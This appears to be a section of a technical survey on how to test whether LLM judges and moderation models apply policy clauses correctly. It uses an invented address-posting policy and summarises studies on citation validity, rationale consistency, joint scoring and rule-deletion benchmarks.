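A clause applies to a case only if the case meets all of several conditions. The right-hand column of this table shows each condition applied to the neighbour's post, with rules added to the platform's policy where needed.

| Element | What to check | The address post |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Do the facts meet every condition? | The user must have published a home address, and the neighbour must not have consented. |
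| Definitions | Do the facts fit the terms as the policy defines them? | If "home" means a main residence, clause 4.1 does not protect the neighbour's holiday cottage. |
| Exceptions | Does an exception take the case out? | If clause 4.1 exempts business addresses, it may not protect a neighbour who runs a hair salon at home. |
| Dates | Was the provision in force at the relevant time? | If the platform added clause 7.3 in June, it does not cover a post from May. |
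| Jurisdiction and scope | Does the provision cover this place, person and kind of content? | If clause 4.1 covers only public posts, it does not cover a private message. |
| Priority | Does another provision override this one? | If a clause protecting news reports overrides 4.1 but not 7.3, a news report with the address can still break 7.3. |

A citation must pass all six elements to be accepted. Much of the information the checker needs is outside the cited clause, in the definitions section, the version history or a clause several pages away. A judge that sees only the rationale and the cited clause can therefore score whether the clause says what is claimed, but not whether it applies to the case.

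Errors of this kind are common even in specialist tools. *Hallucination-Free?* counts an authority as inapplicable if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerns the wrong statute, or has been overruled. Such authorities appeared in 23–38% of the hallucinations it found, depending on the tool. In an example from *LexAgentHallu*, a model uses a local regulation to override a higher-ranking statute.

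Exceptions can have exceptions. Suppose clause 4.1 exempts business addresses unless the owner also lives there. The home address of the neighbour with the salon loses its protection under the first exception and regains it under the second. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested such chains with an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 cases correctly. Simpson and colleagues ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, and the model got all 70 wrong, each time turning down an applicant who qualified.

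A prompt aimed at this mistake reduced the wrong refusals from seven to four, but it introduced 20 wrong approvals, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. In April, Simpson and colleagues repeated the original test under the same model name, and the error rate had dropped from 10% to 1.5%. They work for a company that develops a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in finding failures. This makes it easier to believe their finding that the failures mostly disappeared within weeks. Because of such changes, anyone relying on a measured accuracy has to keep measuring it.

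### "Not applicable" as a verdict

A post about gardening doesn't break clause 4.1, but counting it as compliant would be misleading. Suppose 95 of 100 posts contain no address, three contain one with consent, and two contain one without consent. Counting "not applicable" as compliance gives a compliance rate of 98%, but the rate is 60% among the five posts to which the clause applies.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, had LLM judges choose between "met", "violated" and "not applicable". They wrote 12 rules for how a helper should behave in a support conversation, each in Korean and English and in four forms. The first form was a plain requirement, and the second was a negated sentence with the same meaning. The third added a condition, such as "if the client has not asked for advice". The fourth expressed the same condition as an exception, in this case for clients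 who have asked for advice.

A judge should return the same verdict for two forms of a rule that mean the same thing, but six low-cost models often did not. Their verdicts differed between the condition and exception forms in 14.9% of cases with Korean rules and 11.0% with English ones. Between the plain and negated forms, they differed in 14.1% and 12.1% of cases, respectively. This test needs no answer key, because when two verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong. It gives only a minimum for the number of errors, since a judge can get both forms wrong in the same way.

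A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better. On conversations constructed for the test, its verdicts never differed between condition and exception with Korean rules, and differed in 2.2% of cases with English ones. Han and Kim can't tell whether this is due to the model's size or to its use of reasoning, which they had turned off or down in the other six models.

The models also agreed less when a requirement had an exception. On the constructed conversations, average kappa between models from different companies was 0.89 for plain requirements in English and 0.73 for requirements with an exception. In Korean, the figures were 0.83 and 0.60. Over the whole test, kappa was 0.745 with English rules and 0.687 with Korean ones. Counting "not applicable" as "met" left this gap almost unchanged, so confusion between those two labels does not explain it.

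Asking for a rationale before the verdict increased agreement on matched cases. Kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rules and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones. Han and Kim had no human verdicts to compare with, so they could not check whether accuracy also rose. A model can also read the facts correctly and still return the wrong verdict, a failure of entailment that the next section covers. For example, one model correctly explained that the helper had summarised the conversation, then returned "violated" under a negated rule that required a summary.

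Claude wrote all the test materials, which may have given an advantage to the two Claude models among the six judges. The gap between the languages was larger without those two judges.

### Literal and intended readings

Some of the disagreement was about how literally to take a rule. In 36 of Han and Kim's cases, the client only hinted at the situation that triggers the exception. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Clause 4.1 could raise the same problem. If the neighbour had once written "come round any time, everyone knows where I live", a literal reader would find no consent to publishing the address, but another might find it implied.

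An action can also break a rule's wording without defeating its purpose, or the reverse. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about a flat where shoes are forbidden to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording but doesn't dirty the floor, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet follows the wording but does dirty it. People give weight to both wording and purpose when judging whether someone broke the rule, and earlier experiments found that language models' verdicts correlate very highly with people's.

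A user who posts a photo of the neighbour's front door with a pin on a map has arguably not published an address, but the post does what clause 4.1 is meant to prevent. Two careful moderators could disagree about whether the clause applies. A platform that wants consistent verdicts should tell its moderators and models which reading it prefers. Otherwise, an evaluation will count some reasonable readings as errors.

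### Support by analogy

So far, support has meant that the passage alone confirms the statement. Lawyers often cite a decision on the weaker ground that the earlier case resembles the present one. Suppose a platform once ruled that naming the hotel where an actress was staying broke clause 4.1, and a moderator now cites that ruling against a post that names the shelter where a woman is living. The hotel ruling doesn't imply anything about shelters, so the moderator is arguing that both posts reveal where a person sleeps, and that this is what mattered in the first case.

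A scorer that requires strict entailment will mark this citation as unsupported, while one that accepts similarity will pass it but may also pass an irrelevant ruling on the same topic, such as one about a restaurant's address. Verma suggests first finding the relevant part of the cited decision, then judging whether it supports the specific claim. The second step still takes legal judgement, and experts differ, which limits how certain any automatic score based on their answers can be. The three analysts in that study were unanimous on nine of ten citations from opinions and eight of ten from briefs. One of them agreed with the intended answers for briefs only 70% of the time, while the other two agreed more than 90% of the time.

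A related problem with scoring against a reference answer is that a low similarity score can reflect either a conflict with the cited source or a harmless difference. Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, compared paragraphs of legal analysis written by language models with the paragraphs judges had written at the same point. In one example, the judge listed three cases in a row to support a single point, while the model discussed each separately. Both are acceptable, but a measure of similarity to the judge's text would penalise the model. In their 20 test paragraphs, harmless differences of this kind made up 36% of the labels they assigned, and conflicts with the cited source made up 45%.

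Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CitaLaw*, score the parts of an analogy separately. They extract the circumstances, the unlawful act and the decision from each precedent, and a model checks each part against its counterpart in the sentence that cites the case. In the shelter example, the acts and the decisions would match closely and the circumstances less so. Separate scores let a reviewer see where the two cases differ, which a single score would not show. The reviewer still has to judge whether the difference between a hotel and a shelter matters.

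Arguing that such a difference does matter is called distinguishing a case, and it can cause errors in models that check citations. Verma tested models on about 25 valid citations to cases that had been distinguished from another case. GPT-4o wrongly rejected about three-quarters of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected none. The sample is too small to rank the models, but a checker that treats any sign of disagreement between cases as a lack of support will reject some carefully argued citations.

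## Whether the stated reasons lead to the verdict

A model can cite the right clauses, report them accurately and apply them to the right case, yet still return a verdict that does not follow from them. A checker can find this fault by writing out the premises in the rationale and asking whether the verdict follows from them.

### From the rule to the verdict

Under clause 4.1, the complete argument about the neighbour's post has five lines:

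1. Rule: users must not publish a person's home address without that person's consent.
2. Facts: the user posted the address where the neighbour lives, and the neighbour never agreed to this.
3. Conditions: the post therefore publishes a home address, and consent is absent.
4. Exceptions: none applies.
5. Verdict: the post violates the policy.

Suppose that three models quote clause 4.1 correctly and return "violates", but give these reasons:

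- "The post contains the neighbour's home address." The rationale leaves out consent, so a step is missing.
- "The post contains the neighbour's home address, and the neighbour had agreed to this." The verdict contradicts the reasons.
- "The post contains the neighbour's home address, and it is unclear whether the neighbour agreed." The verdict is stronger than the evidence.

A missing step may be harmless, since a moderator can look up whether the neighbour agreed. A contradiction is worse, because either the stated fact or the verdict must be wrong and the rationale doesn't show which. If consent really is unclear, the model should defer the verdict, as Lu and colleagues do with their "underdetermined" label.

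An "allowed" verdict takes more work to justify than a "violates" verdict because it requires showing that the post breaks no clause, while a violation requires showing only one broken clause. A rationale that concludes "allowed" because the neighbour consented addresses clause 4.1 but omits clause 7.3, which the post breaks with or without consent.

Raina and colleagues describe an example from their study of freedom-of-expression cases. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. An unlawful interference is a violation whatever the answers to the last two questions. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, which concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding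 that the interference was not lawful". It should have returned "violation" on that ground, but it moved on to the next question. The court itself found the interference lawful and proportionate.

### Joint scoring

Accuracy doesn't reflect any of these faults. Joint scoring gives credit for a correct verdict only if the evidence for it is also valid. An early example is the 2018 FEVER score, from a benchmark in which systems check claims against Wikipedia. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" counted only if it was correct and the system had also returned a complete set of the sentences annotators had marked as evidence. Any complete set would do, which matters when a verdict is overdetermined. For the neighbour's post, a fair scorer has to accept either clause 4.1 or clause 7.3.

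The FEVER score does not check the reasoning from the evidence to the verdict. Here is a stricter version, applied to ten invented posts. A clause is valid if it exists, the rationale reports it accurately, and it applies to the post.

| Posts | Verdict correct? | Clauses valid? | Verdict follows? | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| 6 | Yes | No, it cites clause 4.9 | No | 0 |
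| 7 | Yes | Yes | No, it never mentions consent | 0 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No, it says the neighbour agreed | 0 |
| 9 | No | Yes | No, it finds a breach of clause 7.3 and returns "allowed" | 0 |
| 10 | No | Yes | Yes, but it wrongly says the neighbour agreed | 0 |

The rationale for post 10 goes through every clause and reaches "allowed" by valid steps from a false factual claim. Accuracy is 80%, the clauses are valid in 90% of cases, and the verdict follows from the stated reasons in 60%. The joint score is 50%, which can't be calculated from the other three figures because it depends on how the faults overlap. If every fault had fallen on a different post, seven posts would have failed and the joint score would be 30%, while with as much overlap as possible it would be 60%.

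Three of the eight correct verdicts (37.5%) have faulty rationales. These three make up 30% of all posts, but the 37.5% figure is more useful to someone who already knows the verdict is right and wants to know whether to trust the explanation.

A joint score also adds up the grader's mistakes on each check. If a grader passes 95% of sound rationales on each of two checks, and its mistakes are independent, even a perfect model would score only about 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

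Scores that combine the verdict and the reasoning can give partial credit. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes the Thai Bar Council's scale for exam essays. A correct final answer gets 9 or 10 points if the reasoning is very good, but at most 1 if the reasoning is unusable. That is less than a wrong answer with good reasoning, which gets 2 to 4. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination of correctness and reasoning quality as a training reward for a guard model.

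### Hiding the verdict

Another test is to remove the verdict from the rationale and have a reader guess it. A reader who learns that clause 4.1 requires consent, and that the neighbour consented, will guess "allowed". If the model returned "violates", its rationale contradicts its verdict. If the rationale never mentions consent, a careful reader will answer "can't tell".

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, ran this test on LLM judges that compare two answers to the same request. The judges decide which answer is better, or call a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. People also made the same comparisons and wrote down their reasons. Readers of English, Norwegian and Urdu then received 390 rationales by LLM judges and 75 by people, without the request or the answers. They correctly inferred the verdict from 99% of the human rationales.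 Where two readers saw the same LLM rationale, they agreed on the verdict 92% of the time.

When a judge's verdict differed from the human one, readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human verdict from 2%. For most of the rest, they could not tell which verdict the rationale supported. The rationales therefore usually fit the judges' verdicts, even though a person had rejected those verdicts. Verdict recovery can show that a rationale fits its verdict, but it doesn't check the facts in the rationale, so post 10 would pass despite its false fact.

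One annotator labelled each comparison and a second person reviewed it, but people can reasonably differ about which answer sounds more natural, so "wrong" may be too strong a word for some of these verdicts. The same test would tell us more about errors if it used legal or policy verdicts, where more of the answers are clear.

Paying readers is expensive, so Mikhailov and colleagues also used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. It recovered the judge's verdict from 70% of the same rationales and the human verdict from 14%. Over all 390 rationales, it agreed with the readers 72% of the time (kappa 0.58). It recovered only 56% of human verdicts from human rationales in Yoruba, compared with 81–88% in the other six languages, so an entailment model needs testing on human rationales in each language before anyone relies on it.

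A rationale can also include a statement of the verdict that gives no reason for it, such as "So the first answer is better." When Mikhailov and colleagues masked such statements, the entailment model's recovery of verdicts that differed from the human one fell from 66% to 59%, with each possible verdict weighted equally. Most of what it recovered therefore did not depend on these statements. For the neighbour's post, a tester would have to mask phrases such as "this breaks the rules" as well as the final "violates".

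Readers who know the subject can fill in steps that the rationale leaves out. Most people would guess that a platform bans posting a neighbour's address with a call to go there, so they might answer "violates" even if the rationale omits half the argument. A tester can reduce this problem by using an invented policy with rules that readers don't expect.

### Checklists for the deciding factor

Verdict recovery gives one answer for the whole rationale. A rubric, or list of grading criteria, can show which part is at fault. For the neighbour's post it might ask:

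- Does the rationale identify the lack of consent as the fact that decides the case under clause 4.1?
- Does it apply the clause as written, without adding or dropping a condition?
- Does it rely on the policy, or on a general view that such posts are dangerous?
- Does the verdict match the conclusion of the reasoning?

The third question tests whether the model is applying the policy. A model may condemn the post for a good moral reason that the platform never adopted, and the same reason may lead it to remove posts that the policy allows.

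In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such checklists from expert answers to 224 questions of US law. For a question on medical malpractice in Minnesota, one criterion is that the answer mentions that an expert disclosure affidavit is due after 180 days. A judge calculates what share of the criteria the answer meets (recall) and what share of the answer's claims the expert answer supports (precision). Experts changed about 12% of the model's criteria and discarded fewer than 1%.

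A checklist score combining recall and precision correlated at 0.78 with legal experts' assessments, while a single overall mark from the same model correlated at 0.35. This comparison probably overstates the checklist's advantage, because the experts' assessments also combined recall and precision, unlike the overall mark. Only one expert assessed each answer, so there is no measure of how much experts would agree.

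The method also needs an expert answer for each question. A platform can't write one for every post, but it could write a checklist for each clause and use it on every case that cites that clause. The checklist would miss facts specific to one case, such as the neighbour who runs a hair salon at home.

### Translation into formal logic

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a question that logic software can answer exactly, provided that someone first translates the premises into formulas. Let A mean that the post gives a home address, C that the resident consented, S that the post is spam, U that it urges others to confront someone at home, and V that it violates the policy. The three clauses together become:

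V ↔ (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ S ∨ U

A post violates the policy (V) if and only if it gives an address (A) without consent (¬C), is spam (S), or urges a confrontation (U). From A and ¬C, the software derives V. If the rationale states only A, the software cannot derive V, because the rationale doesn't say that consent was missing. If the rationale states A, C, ¬S and ¬U, the software derives ¬V, so a verdict of "violates" contradicts the rationale.

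The weak point is the translation, which can lead to a bad proof even when the software's logic is flawless. Many logic programs treat anything unstated as false, so if consent is missing from a rationale, they treat it as not given and "prove" a violation. If the translator writes A for any address, the software will prove that the bakery broke the rules by announcing its opening.

A language model that translates the rationale may also repair it. It can infer what an argument about clause 4.1 should contain, so it may add ¬C to complete the argument. A reader should check each formula against the sentence it came from, and reject any formula without a source sentence. Translation also doesn't avoid disputes about meaning, because somebody still has to decide whether "home" includes a holiday cottage before writing A.

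### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Raina and colleagues found almost no relationship between good reasoning and correct verdicts, so it is worth checking both. Across 60 instances that the law students scored, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08. Correct predictions averaged 4.27 out of 5 and incorrect ones 4.20. A prompt that set out the court's four questions raised the average score from 3.95 to 4.45 without improving accuracy.

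This is modest evidence, because nearly all the scores were high and only about a fifth of the predictions were wrong, so even a real relationship would be hard to detect. A comprehensive rationale can also be invalid if it discusses all four questions at length but reaches a verdict that doesn't follow from its answers.

*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) measured invalid reasoning more directly. As a language model writes, it keeps data about the earlier text in a store called the KV cache. To save memory, some systems discard most of this data. Ai and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, reason through each problem, cut the stored reasoning to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and then had the model give its answer with an explanation. An LLM judge marked whether the reasoning was fully correct. A human auditor agreed with 94.6% of its labels on a sample of 400.

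The table shows results with the full cache and with two compression methods, SnapKV and LagKV. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Test and cache | Correct answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, full cache | 67.4% | 4.3% |
| AIME, SnapKV | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, full cache | 57.7% | 42.3% |
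| GPQA-Diamond, LagKV | 57.9% | 90.2% |

On GPQA-Diamond, LagKV compression left accuracy unchanged but more than doubled the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning. Checking accuracy alone would have missed this harm.

The compression figures come from an artificial test that used a very small cache and reasoning the model had already completed, so a trace of the answer could survive even if the argument for it was lost. In a more realistic test, Ai and colleagues compressed the cache throughout on the 2026 AIME problems. The damage was visible in SnapKV's accuracy, which fell to 26.7%, but none of its correct answers had faulty reasoning.

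The full-cache results may matter more for checking verdicts. The same model had faulty reasoning behind 4.3% of its correct answers in mathematics and 42.3% in multiple-choice science. A multiple-choice answer is easier to guess than the whole-number answer to an AIME problem because it is listed among the options. A moderation verdict of "violates" or "allowed" is even easier to guess, so a correct one is probably weak evidence of correct reasoning.

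### One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence

Models often give verdicts that are stronger than their evidence when the evidence is mixed. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave LLM judges claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset whose labels include "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

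The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 18.7% of 150 claims labeled "conflicting" in the dataset. Four newer judges, which Xu tested individually, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. The judges had all the evidence in front of them, so a better search would not have helped. The prompt also included three worked examples and an instruction not to reduce conflicting evidence to one side. With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, the newer judges' rates rose to 59–64%.

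When Xu asked in a new conversation whether the evidence conflicted, two judges recognised that it was two-sided in about two-thirds of the cases where they had given a one-sided verdict. They called it two-sided in fewer than 12% of cases where a one-sided verdict was correct. Xu also tried having judges break the claim into parts before giving a verdict, which reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four newer judges. This recovered only about half of the affected claims, and part of the improvement came from wrongly labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

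A one-sided rationale can pass an entailment check. For example, a reader would find "Studies of healthy people found no shortage of oxygen, so the evidence refutes the claim" reasonable and infer the verdict "refuted" from it. The problem is that the rationale leaves out some of the evidence, so a checker needs the full evidence as well as the rationale.

The true error rates depend on the dataset's labels. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed reasonably well overall (kappa 0.62), but the AVeriTeC paper gives no separate figure for the "conflicting" label. Xu started a new check of those labels but did not finish it. Some of the 150 claims may have evidence that a careful person would call one-sided.

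### Who can grade reasons

Apart from the logic software, all of these methods depend on a person or a model judging text, and the graders often disagree. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studied a smaller kind of model that predicts violations at the European Court of Human Rights without writing reasons. Two methods picked out the parts of each case that had most influenced the prediction. A legal expert then saw only these extracts and judged whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

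The extracts failed on both counts in nine of ten cases for one method and seven of ten for the other. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" that left out the important words. Written rationales are made of sentences, so we can learn little about them from this result, but it can be used to test LLM judges. Three older open-weight models graded the same extracts, along with passages chosen by another expert. Their kappa with the first expert ranged from −0.23 (worse than chance) to 0.40. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 30 sets of extracts.

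LLM judges agree with each other more than they agree with humans. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with the human verdicts. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict the human annotator had rejected, most often by preferring one answer where the annotator saw a tie. Because the judges share so many errors, combining them doesn't help much. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

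Two studies use Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement among models with agreement among people. Alpha resembles kappa but can handle several graders and numerical scores. In Raina and colleagues' study, alpha for comprehensiveness was 0.41 among three LLM judges and 0.09 among three law students. The students were more consistent than this suggests, since their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. They gave mostly 4s and 5s, and lopsided scores lower alpha as they do kappa.

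Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three Bar Council examiners and three leading models grade 15 exam essays, using the same official scale and reference answer. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models. Most of the gap came from three essays that reached the correct conclusion but left out the decisive provision, Section 1023/1 of Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code. Without these essays, alpha was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models.

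One of the three essays explained the idea behind Section 1023/1, which protects people who deal with a company in good faith, but never cited the section. The examiners gave the essay 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. All three models identified the omission, and they gave the essay 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The official scale sets no deduction for a missing citation, so the examiner who gave it a 1 treated the reasoning as unusable, while the other two found it good.

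Akarajaradwong and colleagues extended the test to 26 models. On average, 22 of them scored the three disputed essays within or close to the range of the two lenient examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, and only on two of the three essays. An organisation that chooses the LLM judge closest to the average human score will therefore tend to get the majority's reading, even if its own lawyers prefer the strict one. High agreement among the models would not reveal this mismatch.

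A platform would face the same question with a rationale that explains why consent matters but never cites clause 4.1. It could decide in advance whether such a rationale passes and state this in the grading instructions. Averaging the graders' scores would only hide the disagreement. The Thai examiners' average for the disputed essay is 5.3, which is close to the models' scores but far from any examiner's.

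## Whether the verdict changes when the rule changes

The checks so far examine the rationale. A tester can also change the rule, keep the case the same, and see whether the verdict changes. This tests whether the verdict depends on the rule, and nobody has to grade the rationale.

The table shows how a model that applies the policy should treat the neighbour's post as the tester edits the policy.

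| Edit to the policy | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Violates |
| Delete clause 4.1 | Violates, because clause 7.3 still forbids the post |
| Delete clauses 4.1 and 7.3 | Allowed |
| Replace the whole policy with the rules of a car park | Allowed |
| Reverse clauses 4.1 and 7.3, so that they permit what they forbade | Allowed |

### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues ran this test on 3,946 cases from 20 areas, such as European data protection law, US health privacy law and Reddit's policies. Each case pairs a rule with a description of what someone did, and the model answers "compliant" or "non-compliant". The researchers then changed the rule in three ways and left the description alone:

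- Deletion removes the rule.
- A swap replaces it with a rule from a different area.
- Negation changes "must" to "must not" and "shall" to "shall not". The test skips rules that contain neither word.

Let V(d, R) be the model's verdict on description d under rule R, and let R′ be the altered rule. The score for one case is

S = 1 if V(d, R) ≠ V(d, R′), and S = 0 otherwise.

The average of S over all cases is the share of verdicts that changed. The table gives this share for each edit, along with accuracy before and after deletion.

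| Model | Changed by deletion | Changed by swap | Changed by negation | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

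Overall, about 7% of verdicts changed. Llama Guard 3 answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time, so its verdicts had little room to change.

Deleting the rule made 94 of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts wrong but, judging from the table, also corrected about 110 wrong ones. For Mistral-7B, it made 120 correct verdicts wrong and corrected about 180 wrong ones. Only Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, clearly did better with the rule than without it. Deleting the rule made 187 of its correct verdicts wrong and corrected about 54 wrong ones.

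Sadhu and colleagues compare the 7% with the roughly 50% they would expect from the general-purpose models if the verdicts before and after the edit were unrelated. This comparison is weak because any model that reads the description will tend to repeat its verdict. A more useful baseline is how often the verdict changes when the tester runs the same prompt twice, which other researchers have measured.

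### When the facts seem to settle the case

The main objection to this test is that many cases are easy. If a hospital sends patient records to a newspaper, most people would call it a violation without reading the rule. A model that has learned what privacy laws usually say would do the same, and its verdict would stay the same when the rule is deleted, even if it reads every rule it receives. The verdict may also stay the same because the model knows of a second law that forbids the same conduct.

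The deletion prompt makes this problem worse. The model must still judge whether the case complies "with the stated rule", although no rule is stated, and it must answer "compliant" or "non-compliant". Guessing the missing rule is a sensible response, and on these cases the guess is usually right.

To answer the objection, Sadhu and colleagues looked only at cases where deleting the rule had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, which suggests the rule mattered. In these cases, swapping the rule for an unrelated one changed 73–78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts and 100% of the guard's. They conclude that the models do follow the rule when the outcome depends on it.

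However, much of that sensitivity comes from how the researchers selected the cases. Suppose a model answers "non-compliant" with the rule and "compliant" without it. An unrelated rule helps it no more than a blank space does, so it will probably answer "compliant" again, which counts as another change. When the researchers randomly reassigned the altered verdicts among the cases, the general-purpose models still showed changes in 67–72% of them. After the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, only Llama-3.1-8B was clearly above its own random figure. The guard's 100% is uninformative because its random figure was also 100%.

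Negation is a better test on these cases because the altered rule stays on the same subject. It changed only 33–52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, though the samples were small (31 to 53 cases per model). Together, the deletion and negation results suggest that these models use the rule in a small minority of cases and don't always detect when it has been reversed.

The study has other limits. All five models date from 2024. The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, or about 50 words, so a model could not react to changes after that point. The result also varies with the material. When Llama-3.3-70B judged statements about contracts, the three edits changed 32% of its verdicts, compared with 8% in the main test. It judged 79% of those statements correctly, so random answers alone don't explain the higher figure.

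Sadhu and colleagues gave each model the full rule this time and told it to copy out the most relevant clause before answering. They tested this prompt on cases where Llama-3.3-70B's verdict had stayed the same after every edit. No model's accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 2.8 percentage points. There was little room for improvement, since the two Llama models they checked most closely already got more than 92% of these cases right.

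### Cases that give away the answer

The most serious limit is the dataset. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of the dataset's case descriptions reveals the correct verdict. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and measured its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen compliant case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If two violations get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two compliant cases get 0.6 and 0.1, the violation scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a violation with a compliant case, so AUROC is 0.75.

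The word-frequency classifier scored 0.90 with both the rule and the description, and 0.93 with only the description. A model therefore doesn't need the rule to do well on this dataset. The researchers found the same fault in four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined. In one of these, legal experts had labelled documents about AI systems, and a classifier given only the words of each document still scored 0.96.

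### Two rules and two scenarios

A better benchmark needs cases that nobody can decide without the rule. If each case only had one strict rule and one permissive rule, a detector could learn that permissive wording means "compliant" and ignore the case. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* solves this with a crossed design, which pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios.

In one example, the rules specify when a bank may make only simplified checks on a dormant account. Both scenarios involve an account holding $2,500, but one belongs to a retail customer and the other to an institution.

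| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: the retail limit is $1,000 and the institutional limit is $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B: the retail limit is $5,000 and the institutional limit is $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Under rule A, the retail account is over its limit (2,500 against 1,000) and the institutional account is under its limit. Rule B swaps the limits, which reverses both verdicts. Each rule appears once with each verdict, and so does each scenario. To get all four cells right, a model has to find the account type in the scenario and the limit for that type in the rule, then compare the number in the scenario with that limit.

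A detector that ignores the rule gives the same answer for a scenario under both rules, so it gets exactly two of the four cells right. One that guesses each cell at random gets all four right with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 6.25%. The share of complete sets is therefore more informative than ordinary accuracy, which would be 50% in both cases.

The benchmark has 200 such sets from eight areas of regulation. The researchers tested several fast detectors on it, including LPG (Li, Zhao and Xiao, *LPG*, 2026). LPG is a guard model that accepts a custom policy and is designed to cite the clause behind each verdict.

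| Detector | AUROC | All four cells right |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.50 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG | 0.54 | 1.0% |
| Best classifier trained on a model's internal activity | 0.67 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one-token answer | 0.51 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.85 | 74.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard apply fixed lists of harms and never received the rule, so they could not have passed. The last two rows both test Llama-3.1-8B on the same rules and scenarios. It got none of the sets completely right when it had to answer immediately, but about three-quarters of them when it could reason first.

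The reasoning figure comes from a subsample of only 40 sets and has a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 85%. Reasoning also used more computation. The result shows that the benchmark is solvable and that a small model from 2024 can apply a rule when it writes out its reasoning. Larger or newer models might pass without doing so, but these results don't cover them.

### Citing the right clause and deciding by it

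LPG gives answers such as "unsafe, policy 3", which seem easy to audit because the reader can see which clause to check. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether the verdict depends on that clause. They took 200 violations from the crossed benchmark and listed each broken rule with four irrelevant rules from other areas. LPG marked 182 of the violations "unsafe". The researchers then edited the list of rules.

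| Edit to the list of rules | "Unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Remove the broken rule and keep the others | 44.5% |
| Remove every rule | 44.5% |
| Replace the broken rule with its permissive counterpart | 7.1% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7% |

The first three edits should change every verdict, because no remaining rule forbids the conduct. Shuffling the list changed 7.5% of verdicts, and the permissive replacement changed about as many. Yet LPG cited the right position in the list 91–95% of the time, including after a shuffle.

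Citing the right clause was fairly easy in this test, because only one rule in each list was on the same subject as the case. Reaching the right verdict was harder, because rule A and its permissive counterpart, rule B, have the same words and the same two numbers in a different order. LPG may therefore have misapplied the limits rather than failed to use the clause at all. That doesn't explain the first row, where the only relevant rule is missing and more than half of the verdicts are unchanged. For an auditor, LPG's citation is good evidence of which clause is relevant to the case but weak evidence that the case breaks it.

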